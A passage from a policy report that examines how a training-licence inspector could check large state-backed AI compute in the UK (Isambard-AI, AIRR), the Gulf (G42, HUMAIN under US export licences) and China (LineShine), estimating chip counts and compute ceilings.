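The Commission doesn't seem to have published a direct reply, but its call addresses some of these points. It invites proposals to fine-tune and run models as well as train them, and to serve users of all sizes. Sites can grow in two phases, which reduces the risk of building too much at once. The law requires an accredited financial institution to examine each bidder's business model. EuroHPC and the states would also be large customers, since they plan to buy up to a third of the computing time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's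 executive vice-president for technology, says that access to computing on this scale is "a strategic necessity for Europe".

These measures answer only part of the criticism. Public buyers can guarantee income for a third of the machine, but their purchases aren't evidence that European companies want the rest. Some of Sieker's argument may be out of date, because worldwide demand for AI chips kept growing in 2026, and a site with power and working chips might find customers abroad. An American AI developer could rent most of a gigafactory that European taxpayers had helped to build. If the contract raised security concerns, the public governance body would have to approve it first, and could require a training licence as a condition.

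## Isambard-AI and the UK's public AI compute

The United Kingdom pays for its main public AI supercomputers itself and universities run them, without the shared ownership that complicates JUPITER. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type as JUPITER but less than a quarter as many. It is part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that gives researchers and small companies free computing time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds AIRR and also contains the AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced AI models. A licence check in Britain could therefore draw on unusual expertise, but DSIT would have an interest in the result.

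### A supercomputer in a car park

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how quickly the project began. In July 2023 the government asked computing centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. Bristol offered to host 3,000 chips. DSIT then asked for the largest machine that the site's 5-megawatt power supply would allow, and the suppliers, HPE and Nvidia, fitted 5,448 chips within that limit. HPE delivered the first 168 in March 2024. According to the University of Bristol's *Speed in every sense* (2025), the university had installed the other 5,280 by June 2025, on a site that had been an empty car park a year earlier.

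Isambard-AI opened on 17 July 2025 and cost £225 million (University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*). McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors expected the total cost to exceed £300 million over five or six years, including electricity and staff. ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI* (2025) gives a Linpack speed of 0.216 exaFLOP/s, which ranked the machine eleventh in the world.

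The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing. The university also ran the procurement and awarded the contract to HPE, so it is probably the legal owner, unless its funding agreement gives ownership to the government. DSIT would then have less authority over the machine than the US Energy Department has over its laboratories' machines, which it owns and whose contractors it can instruct. British universities govern themselves, so a minister would probably need the university's agreement, a suitable clause in the funding terms, or a new law to open Bristol's job logs to a foreign inspector.

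DSIT may not have all the records an inspector would want either. In May 2026 a member of parliament asked when the chips in the two AIRR machines had been bought. Narayan (2026), the responsible minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the department did not hold the purchase dates of individual chips centrally. The universities bought the chips, so a treaty declaration signed by DSIT would depend on inventories kept in Bristol and Cambridge.

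### Dawn, Zenith and the twentyfold target

AIRR's other original machine is Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, which has 1,024 Intel accelerators from the same series as Aurora's. In June 2026 Cambridge launched Zenith, which it built with AMD and Dell. The university's web page *Dawn* listed both machines as part of AIRR in mid-2026. By November the government's page, *AI Research Resource*, named only Isambard-AI and Zenith, so Dawn may have left the service or be about to leave it.

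In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), DSIT promises to increase AIRR's capacity from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The starting figure is the advertised speed of Isambard-AI alone. That is about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, twice the chip's dense 8-bit speed. Measured the same way, 420 AI exaFLOPS would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents. However, the roadmap's explanation of the unit does not specify the number of bits, so the government could reach 420 with much less hardware if it counted the 4-bit speeds that manufacturers advertise for newer chips.

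Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the number of chips at both sites had not changed since July 2025. Zenith opened two months later as part of a £36 million expansion meant to increase Dawn's computing power sixfold. DSIT paid £16 million and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, paid the other £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*.

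The budget gives a rough idea of how much that added. Zenith uses the same chip as Lux, AMD's MI355X, which counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. If Cambridge had spent the whole £36 million (about $48 million) on chips at $30,000 each, it could have bought 1,600, equivalent to 4,000 H100s. Isambard-AI and Zenith together would then provide about 9 per cent of the 2030 target. AMD may have charged less, but even at half that price the two machines would provide about an eighth of the target.

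Most of the planned growth comes later, with DSIT expecting yearly investment to pass £300 million only in 2029. DSIT wants a mixture of dedicated supercomputers and rented cloud computing, with private partners designing, building and possibly operating some of the new machines. AIRR added a call for cloud access in July 2026. Much of the extra capacity could therefore be state-backed but not government-owned, and the usual cloud checks could then apply to the rented part.

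The government has separately budgeted up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, will run. DSIT planned to open it in 2027 with enough capacity to have ranked among the world's five fastest supercomputers in mid-2025. In 2026 Data-Driven Innovation's *‘Step-change’ for UK’s digital horsepower* still described it as forthcoming. The supercomputer will have GPUs and serve both simulation and AI, so a national inventory would have to include it even if it doesn't count towards the AIRR target. The government had paused an earlier plan for a machine of this class, budgeted at about £900 million.

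### How users get time, and how much a project can train

Researchers and companies apply through an online system called AIRRPortal. UKRI runs the open routes. Sovereign AI, a £500 million state fund for British AI start-ups, gives computing time to the companies it backs. The last column of the table below is a calculated upper limit on the computation each project could do on Isambard-AI, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at perfect utilisation.

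| Route | Who it is for | Chip-hours per project | Most training compute possible (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and small tests | up to 10,000 | 7 × 10²² |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | up to 20,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams | 50,000 to 150,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Work on the government's science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
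| Sovereign AI | Companies the fund backs | up to 1 million | 7 × 10²⁴ |

Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* gives the limits for the open routes, and University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the last limit in the table. Even the largest award is only a tenth of the common 10²⁶ threshold, so an inspector who trusted the award records could clear every project in the table without checking its jobs. The main risk would be that several awards go to the same model, or that a project uses more hours than it was awarded.

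The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is fairly well placed to notice when one team holds several awards. Alam (2025), a member of the Bristol team, describes AIRRPortal as a single dashboard from which officials allocate time on both Isambard-AI and Dawn. UKRI could therefore add up a team's awards across the two sites, whereas EuroHPC has to ask national bodies about the awards they make. UKRI could also ask applicants to name the model they intend to train.

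UKRI already has a way to hold back computing time. Innovator applications had to pass an eligibility check and a review by two experts. Successful teams that were new to AIRR then had a one-month trial, in which they had to show they could use the machine effectively before UKRI released the rest of their hours (Startup Mag). UKRI could use the same step to withhold hours from a project that lacked a required licence.

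Anyone checking the hours actually used would have to go to Bristol, where the centre's systems meter and report usage. But Isambard-AI works more like a commercial cloud than most supercomputers do. Some users submit jobs to a scheduler, while others work interactively through a web browser or run their own software on a reserved part of the machine. For a reserved part, the central log might record how many chips a team held and for how long, but not what each chip did. That would still be enough to calculate an upper limit on the team's training compute.

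McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre, told TechInformed that Isambard-AI could train "something like GPT from scratch" and that a latest-generation model would take a few weeks. The whole machine could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in four weeks, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation. That is slightly less compute than was used to train the Swiss model Apertus, so his claim is reasonable for a model of that size but not for the largest commercial models.

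### Should public computing time come with conditions?

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) is the fullest independent assessment of programmes like AIRR. Davies and Vipra wrote it for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that examines the social effects of data and AI. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts from Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US, and held two discussions with academics and campaigners. The interviewees included McIntosh-Smith and the director of EPCC, as well as an official from DSIT. The study therefore has good information on how officials design these programmes, though many of the interviewees had a stake in them. It appeared five months before Isambard-AI fully opened, so it could not cover the results.

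Davies and Vipra class AIRR as direct provision for AI, meaning that the state pays for machines designed for AI work instead of general-purpose supercomputers or vouchers for commercial clouds. They think this suits AI research, including safety research. Their main worry is that private companies will take most of the benefit, either by selling the hardware or by training models on public machines and keeping the profits. They also found that officials had little reliable information about future demand, and that most researchers and start-ups needed only a few chips and help using them.

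Two of their 12 recommendations are directly relevant to a licence check. One is that independent bodies, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, should help manage public compute and allocate its hours. The other is that governments should explore conditions for users, such as publishing findings, sharing trained models and carrying out safety tests. A training licence could be another such condition. An independent allocation body would also be a more reliable source for a foreign inspector than a ministry, because it would have less reason to hide a government's own run.

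DSIT does not appear to have replied to the study, but its roadmap addresses some of the same problems. In it, DSIT promises multi-year funding, which Davies and Vipra wanted after years of changing plans, and more help with software and skills. DSIT also says that existing machines are routinely oversubscribed. That is evidence that researchers need more compute than they get, but demand for free hours does not reliably predict how much a machine twenty times larger would be used.

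The government has only partly adopted conditions on access and independent allocation. Outside experts review proposals for the larger open calls. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, the programme's guidance, requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country, and requires awards to comply with subsidy law. These conditions protect national economic interests more than safety. The roadmap also gives more computing time to the government's own priorities and guarantees "dedicated" access for two parts of DSIT, the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute.

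### The institute that tests models and uses the machine

The government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argues that governments should provide publicly accountable tests of AI systems, and that some national-security tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them. In a 2025 letter published by UK Parliament, a minister said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from".

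The institute was expected to be among the first users of Isambard-AI's initial 168 chips in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer*. In March 2026 it was using the machine to study the risks of advanced AI systems (University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026)). Slides from a workshop hosted by STFC, a research council within UKRI, list separate shares of the machine for the institute, public calls and the university (STFC 2024). The university's share is about 5 per cent, but the government does not seem to have published the institute's.

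Publishing that percentage would save an inspector much of the work. If Isambard-AI ran for a year without a break, at perfect utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, it could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so a user would need at least 29 per cent of the machine to reach 10²⁶ in that time. If DSIT could prove that the institute's share was smaller, an inspector could rule out a run of that size without seeing any of the institute's jobs.

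The institute might object to showing more, because its work could involve unreleased models lent by companies or tests related to weapons. The government is already guarded about this work. In January 2026 Narayan declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing. So the institute's share of Isambard-AI could be the hardest part of the machine for a foreign inspector to examine.

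Those specialists would still be useful to an inspection. The institute mostly tests finished models, which is different from measuring the computation used to train them. But its staff understand how developers build models and know from their own work what AI jobs look like on Isambard-AI. They could help Bristol rehearse a licence check, as Livermore's staff could on Tuolumne.

The institute's staff would be less convincing as the only inspectors of a British machine. Suppose a start-up backed by Sovereign AI exceeded its award and trained a model without a licence. DSIT would have paid for the machine and supported the start-up, and its own institute would be investigating. The staff might be scrupulous, but other countries would have little reason to accept the finding on trust. Specialists from another country could repeat the check, using methods the institute had helped develop.

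### Defence computing

Much less is public about Britain's defence computers. The Ministry of Defence does not seem to publish anything like AIRR's chip counts and access rules. The United States publishes El Capitan's size and job limits, even though the machine's work is secret.

Some defence research takes place on the open machines. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a call for proposals in June 2025, offered time on Isambard-AI to university and public-sector researchers and listed "AI for defence and national security" among its priorities. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the applications. UKRI's guidance for Gateway users also includes defence in its list of industries. These projects would appear in the same award records as medical or climate research, but an inspector could learn nothing from those records about machines that the ministry runs for itself.

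Isambard-AI also shows how small a secret machine could be. Its main hall, including the power and cooling equipment, had to fit into about 550 square metres. The whole system draws less than 5 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to find it reliably. A defence ministry could put a copy on an existing base, where another fenced compound would attract little attention. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, the copy could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine months. Unless the ministry declared it, an inspector would probably have to start with the sales records of companies such as HPE and Nvidia and look for chips that were not in any declared machine.

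## The Gulf: state companies, foreign partners and American export licences

In the Gulf, the US government already watches chip sales, because advanced American AI chips generally need an export licence to go there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that issues these licences, can refuse a sale or set conditions for it. The main state-backed buyers are G42 in the United Arab Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia. Both work with foreign partners, and the roles vary from project to project:

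| Project | Owner | Operator | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | Oracle | Government agencies and regulated industries |
| Stargate UAE (1 gigawatt) | G42 is building it; owner of the chips unclear | OpenAI and Oracle, under the original plan | OpenAI, including services for Emirati agencies and companies |
| Rest of the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus | G42 is to build it | G42 with American companies | American cloud companies and other approved providers |
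| HUMAIN Cloud | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Saudi agencies, companies and foreign AI developers |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | DataVolt | DataVolt | Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, and later tenants |

### G42, MGX and the Abu Dhabi campus

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A foreign inspector who asked G42 for its records would therefore in effect be asking a senior official. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) lists Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake among G42's private shareholders. G42's cloud division, Core42, rents out computing power. MGX is a separate Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI and data centres. It doesn't seem to run a large machine itself, so an inspector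 would be more likely to find its name among a site's investors than in the site's job logs.

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt campus planned for 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. According to the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 will build the campus and several American companies will help run it. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, writes that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

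Stargate UAE is the campus's first phase and would use a fifth of its planned power. G42 (2025) said it was building the $30 billion cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026.

The rest of the campus may not be built on a single site. In early 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. The first phase is going ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Officials are considering underground buildings for later phases, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.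 G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Dispersal would make inspection harder. Satellites could easily find a 200-megawatt complex in flat desert, but they might reveal little about the size of a data centre inside a mountain. Inspectors would also have to visit each site, and they might face stricter terms of entry at a military site than at a commercial one.

The Abu Dhabi government cloud is smaller and already running. CNAS lists the Department of Government Enablement as its owner and Oracle as its operator, with Core42 and G42 supplying the infrastructure. It is unclear whether the department owns the chips or only buys a service. Either way, Oracle would presumably have the job records. An American court could order Oracle to produce them, but Abu Dhabi could object that the cloud is meant to keep government data inside the emirate.

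### HUMAIN and its tenants

Ownership is simpler in Saudi Arabia. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns HUMAIN, which it launched in May 2025. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that HUMAIN is preparing to go public but has not announced a date or size. Having outside shareholders might lead HUMAIN to disclose more about its finances, but company accounts rarely include job logs.

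Arrangements differ between HUMAIN's sites. At Oxagon, an industrial zone in the planned city of Neom, HUMAIN is developing a campus with DataVolt, a data-centre company that will own and operate it. Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts, half of what is now under construction, starting in late 2027. It expects to install Nvidia-powered equipment for its own customers, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. If one of those customers trained a large model at Oxagon, Nebius would have the job records and DataVolt would have the power readings, while HUMAIN might have only the contract.

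HUMAIN also runs its own cloud. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that the cloud's Nvidia B300 chips already serve Saudi agencies and businesses, that AMD chips are also in service, and that the American software company Adobe is moving some work onto HUMAIN's Qualcomm chips. Amazon's planned Saudi cloud is a separate commercial project. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, expected it to open in 2026.

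### Chips announced, licensed and running

| | Announced | Licensed for export | Running in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | No public figure | More than 4,000 |
| G42, including Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE, perhaps 430,000 to 500,000 chips | Up to 35,000 in November 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | No public figure |
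| HUMAIN | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 in November 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm chips; no public total |

The chip figure for Stargate UAE is estimated from its power capacity. HUMAIN's next order is for about 6,000 B300 chips in 14 megawatts of capacity, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of other equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in late 2025. At those rates, the 35,000 chips licensed for G42 would need 70 to 80 megawatts, less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

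The first licensed chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to a speech by its ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, reported in Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*. He did not say how many had arrived, but said the first 200 megawatts would start up "very soon". Reuters still described that capacity as due in September, and neither G42 nor OpenAI seems to have announced since then that it is running.

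HUMAIN's plans are even further ahead of its hardware. Business Recorder reported that on the day the United States licensed up to 35,000 chips for the company, HUMAIN said it planned to buy 600,000, so the licence covered about 6 per cent of the plan. In July 2026 Air Street Press still listed the 600,000 as only announced. In October HUMAIN set out a firmer programme of 27,000 Nvidia chips, with the 6,000 B300s starting in the last quarter of 2026 and 21,000 of the newer Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027. The company nevertheless aims for 1.7 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 (EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026)).

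Even the licensed quantities would matter for a training licence. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, 35,000 of them equal about 88,000 H100s, nearly four times as many as JUPITER has. At 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a common threshold, in less than three weeks. The 6,000 B300s alone would need just over three months.

The unit in the licences could cause disputes. The Commerce Department set the limit as the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, so a faster chip should use up more of it. If one Vera Rubin chip counted as two GB300s, HUMAIN's 21,000 would count as 42,000, which is over the limit. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two processors. The estimated price of $1 billion for 35,000, or about $29,000 each, suggests that the limit refers to single processors.

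### What an export licence demands

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a public rulebook for such sales that sorted countries into tiers and set security and reporting safeguards for approved operators. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the rule as defunct (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). The Trump administration has instead negotiated with individual governments and companies. For G42, the process went roughly as follows.

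1. The governments agreed on general terms. Reuters reports that the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres. The May 2025 announcement also reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

2. BIS approved a quantity of chips for a named company. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the November 2025 approvals for G42 and HUMAIN conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

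3. G42 set up security controls. It calls them its Regulated Technology Environment, and says that it secured approval for them under Commerce Department guidelines (Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*). Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* describes plans to verify each chip's location, track the hardware cryptographically, and maintain a continuous view of how the chips are used.

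4. The operators must screen customers. The two governments agreed to strengthen these "know-your-customer" checks, which should help to keep out Chinese companies that rent computing power through an intermediary.

5. G42 reports to BIS, which monitors whether it is meeting the conditions. Al Otaiba has described the UAE's safeguards as under "joint oversight" with the United States.

HUMAIN has the same limit on chips and the same general requirements, but less is known about how it meets them. It has set aside 50 of the 84 megawatts in its October programme (about 60 per cent) for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). This may be a commercial contract rather than a share that Washington required.

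Two of the five steps, location checks and customer screening, would supply records that a training-licence inspector needs. The first supports a chip inventory, and the second helps to identify users. But the system exists mainly to stop chips or computing power from reaching China. An approved American company could train a model of any size in Abu Dhabi without breaking the published conditions.

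### The July 2026 exemptions

In July 2026 BIS changed the process for the UAE. Its final rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moved the country into Country Group A:5, which includes NATO members and other close partners. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, a law firm's note, corrects press reports that the rule had made sensitive goods licence-free in general. BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips and exempted particular recipients. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*, an analysis by another law firm, sets out how the rule treats each kind of buyer:

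| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed for 270 days, until April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a favourable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS approves the company by name |

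A company that wants to join the exempt list applies to BIS, which has 30 days to decide and must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS considers the company's record and its ability to comply with export rules. G42 and Core42 can apply in the same way to keep their status after April, or become "U.S. companies".

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. If a Dubai start-up that is not on the list wanted to buy 1,000 chips through Microsoft and install them in its own building, the seller would need a licence. The start-up's status would be less clear if it rented the same chips from Microsoft's cloud, because it would use them without taking delivery. An inspector would want to know how BIS treats that case, because most developers would train a model on rented chips.

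The rule probably matters most for government-owned machines. The Emirati defence ministry can now buy American AI chips without applying for a licence, and its exemption has no 270-day limit. Separate restrictions on certain uses and users still apply. But if the ministry bought 10,000 Blackwell chips, an inspector would have only the suppliers' records to examine, because there would be no licence application.

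Saudi Arabia is not in Group A:5 (Reuters, *US makes it easier to export certain military items*), so HUMAIN still depends on export licences. The equipment for HUMAIN's American customer would presumably need a licence too, because the exemptions for American companies apply only in the UAE.

### What remains secret, and what happens on a breach

The quantities and the list of exempt buyers are public, but the conditions that would help an inspector most are not. When the Commerce Department announced the November approvals, BIS was still discussing the security and reporting requirements with the two companies. Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not give Bloomberg the details. Neither government seems to have published what G42 reports, how often it reports, or whether American officials can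 read its job logs. It is also unclear whether the November conditions cover the chips that G42 has received without a licence since July.

BIS does publish such conditions in other cases. Its January 2026 rule on certain chip exports to China and Macau sets out detailed certification requirements. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the intended recipients must adopt a compliance framework and demonstrate it to the US government's satisfaction. Outsiders can therefore read more about the terms for a Chinese buyer than about those for G42.

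After a breach, BIS can suspend or revoke a licence, fine the companies involved, and ban a company from receiving American goods. It could presumably also remove a company from the exempt list. American export rules still apply after delivery, so G42 could not lawfully pass its chips to an unapproved company, even inside the UAE. These legal measures cannot shut down a machine that is already running, so the US government would need the operator's cooperation or would have to threaten something else that the host valued. Neither G42 nor HUMAIN appears to have faced a public penalty under these approvals, so it is not known how severely BIS would treat a breach.

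### Does American leverage survive delivery?

Supporters of the sales argue that American chips and operators keep the Gulf sites within reach of American law. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo from a Washington think tank, presents the November approvals as a regulatory precedent for dealing with other countries on AI. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called G42's monitoring plans potentially "unprecedented". CNAS gives some support to the argument that dependence on American technology preserves this reach. It found that national data centres only move a country's reliance on American technology from one layer to another, and it does not foresee any state project outside China being wholly independent of American suppliers in the near term.

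The opposing argument is that this influence is strongest before the chips arrive. Once they are installed, the host's police control the building, and its government can order foreign staff to leave. Phillips-Robins, who knows the licensing system from advising the US commerce secretary until 2025, wrote about hosting with colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation. They argue that the countries hosting AI data centres will help to decide who controls the technology, and they want most of the capacity to stay in democracies. They also estimate that the UAE can open a data centre in about 22 months, against 24 in the United States, before any delay from the war. That speed gives the UAE leverage, because American developers are short of sites with electricity.

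The evidence from before the chips were delivered mostly favours the supporters. In October 2025 G42 was reportedly not among the first companies allowed to receive chips in the UAE, and it responded by advertising its "gold-standard" security (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). It got approval the following month. A US official praised its safeguards at a congressional hearing in February 2026 (MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026)). The first chips arrived by May, when Al Otaiba said that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). Withholding chips clearly helped Washington obtain promises. It is harder to tell how well G42 has kept them, because the favourable accounts come from G42 and the two governments that made the deal.

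The July rule, which relaxed American controls two months after the first delivery was announced, is harder to reconcile with the supporters' case. The UAE is the only member of Group A:5 outside the multilateral export-control agreements. BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. American officials were therefore weighing chip security against military cooperation and investment. If a treaty body asked them to press the UAE for access to a machine, they would have to weigh the request against the same interests, including the American bases in the country.

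The United States kept some influence over G42 by making the company's exemption expire. EnterpriseAM reports that the demand that G42 become an American company takes up 17 words of a roughly 5,000-word rule, and that export-control experts had never seen such a condition. They do not know whether registering a company in an American state would be enough or G42 would have to sell a majority of its shares. G42 has reportedly held exploratory talks about such a sale.

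Which change G42 made would matter to an inspector. A US court could order an American majority owner to hand over records, and G42 might no longer count as state-backed. If G42 only changed its registration address, Sheikh Tahnoun would still control it. If G42 did neither and BIS refused to renew its exemption, G42 would lose easy access to new chips but keep those it had already installed. That could still be a serious threat while Stargate UAE needs several hundred thousand more chips, although OpenAI and Oracle have their own exemptions and might be able to import them instead.

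The war has also shown how much depends on the host government. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. American ownership did not protect those sites. Emirati authorities are now deciding where to put the rest of the campus and how to defend it. They have not publicly refused an American demand about chips already in the country, so the opponents' central prediction remains untested.

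Other countries would have a separate reason to doubt American supervision. G42's monitoring system sends its information to Washington, and the largest user of Stargate UAE is to be OpenAI, an American company. If OpenAI trained a model there without an international licence, the United States would be reporting on one of its own leading developers. China in particular would be unlikely to accept that report as proof. A treaty body would therefore need its own access to G42's records. The UAE has at least accepted the principle of foreign monitoring in exchange for chips.

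## LineShine and China's state computing centres

American influence over the Gulf sites depends on American chips that the Gulf states cannot make. LineShine, China's largest publicly known state supercomputer, does not use American chips. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen and has headed the TOP500 since June 2026. According to the centre, its processors, network, storage and system software are all Chinese (Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026)). An inspector would therefore have no export licence to consult, and probably no foreign supplier's sales records.

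The TOP500 entry lists 13,789,440 cores, which at 304 cores per processor makes 45,360 processors in 22,680 two-processor nodes. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating the human brain with LineShine, gives the same number of nodes. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* gives 20,480 nodes, while Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, lists more than 90 cabinets of 256 nodes each, or at least 23,040 nodes. The last two counts differ by more than 5,000 processors. As with El Capitan, the counts probably differ because they were made at different times or left out some nodes.

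### Why LineShine leads one ranking and trails in another

LineShine's designers built matrix circuits into each core of its processor, the LX2, instead of adding accelerators. *Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on simulating charged particles, describes how these circuits work at 64 bits. They take eight numbers from one table and eight from another, multiply all 64 pairs, and add the results to running totals, for a total of 128 operations. If each of the 304 cores does this once per clock tick, 1.55 billion times a second, the processor performs 6.03 × 10¹³ operations per second, the 64-bit peak that Dongarra reports.

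LineShine and El Capitan have almost the same theoretical 64-bit peak, about 2.74 exaFLOP/s. LineShine leads on Linpack because it reached 80 per cent of its peak, while El Capitan reached 66 per cent.

The LX2 gains much less speed at lower precision than El Capitan's chips do. Its peak speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, so its 16-bit peak is four times its 64-bit peak. For El Capitan's chips the ratio is about sixteen. LineShine's 16-bit peak is 10.9 exaFLOP/s, and its HPL-MxP score of 7.92 is 72 per cent of that. Aurora and Frontier both scored above 10.9, so LineShine could not have placed higher than fourth in June even with perfect software.

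LineShine is harder to convert to H100-equivalents because the result depends on the arithmetic used. Each processor can do about 9.6 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit integer operations per second, just under half as many as an H100, so the whole machine would count as roughly 22,000 H100-equivalents. But integer arithmetic suits running a finished model better than training one. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine's peak equals that of about 11,000 H100s. This is less than half of JUPITER's peak, although LineShine scored higher on HPL-MxP.

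### What its builders say about AI training

Lu Yutong, the chief designer, presents LineShine as a way to combine scientific simulation and AI on one machine. The centre's announcement, published in Huanqiu's *刷新世界算力新高度 “灵晟”问鼎全球超算TOP500* (2026), lists "scientific AI" and large-model inference among the machine's uses. Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) attributes a similar list to an official of a Shenzhen computing association. Neither list includes training large language models. Maruccia (2026) does include it in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, but no published run seems to support the claim.

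Dongarra is more cautious. He writes that the system "is said to support both AI inference and training", and that its software library works with PyTorch, a standard program for training models. The documented runs are for science:

- One team trained a model with 6.3 billion parameters to compress satellite images. Tom's Hardware reports a sustained speed of 1.54 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 15 per cent of peak.
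- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained models that predict the forces between atoms. The largest had 11.5 billion parameters and ran at 1.2 exaFLOP/s, or 24 per cent of peak, in 32-bit arithmetic.

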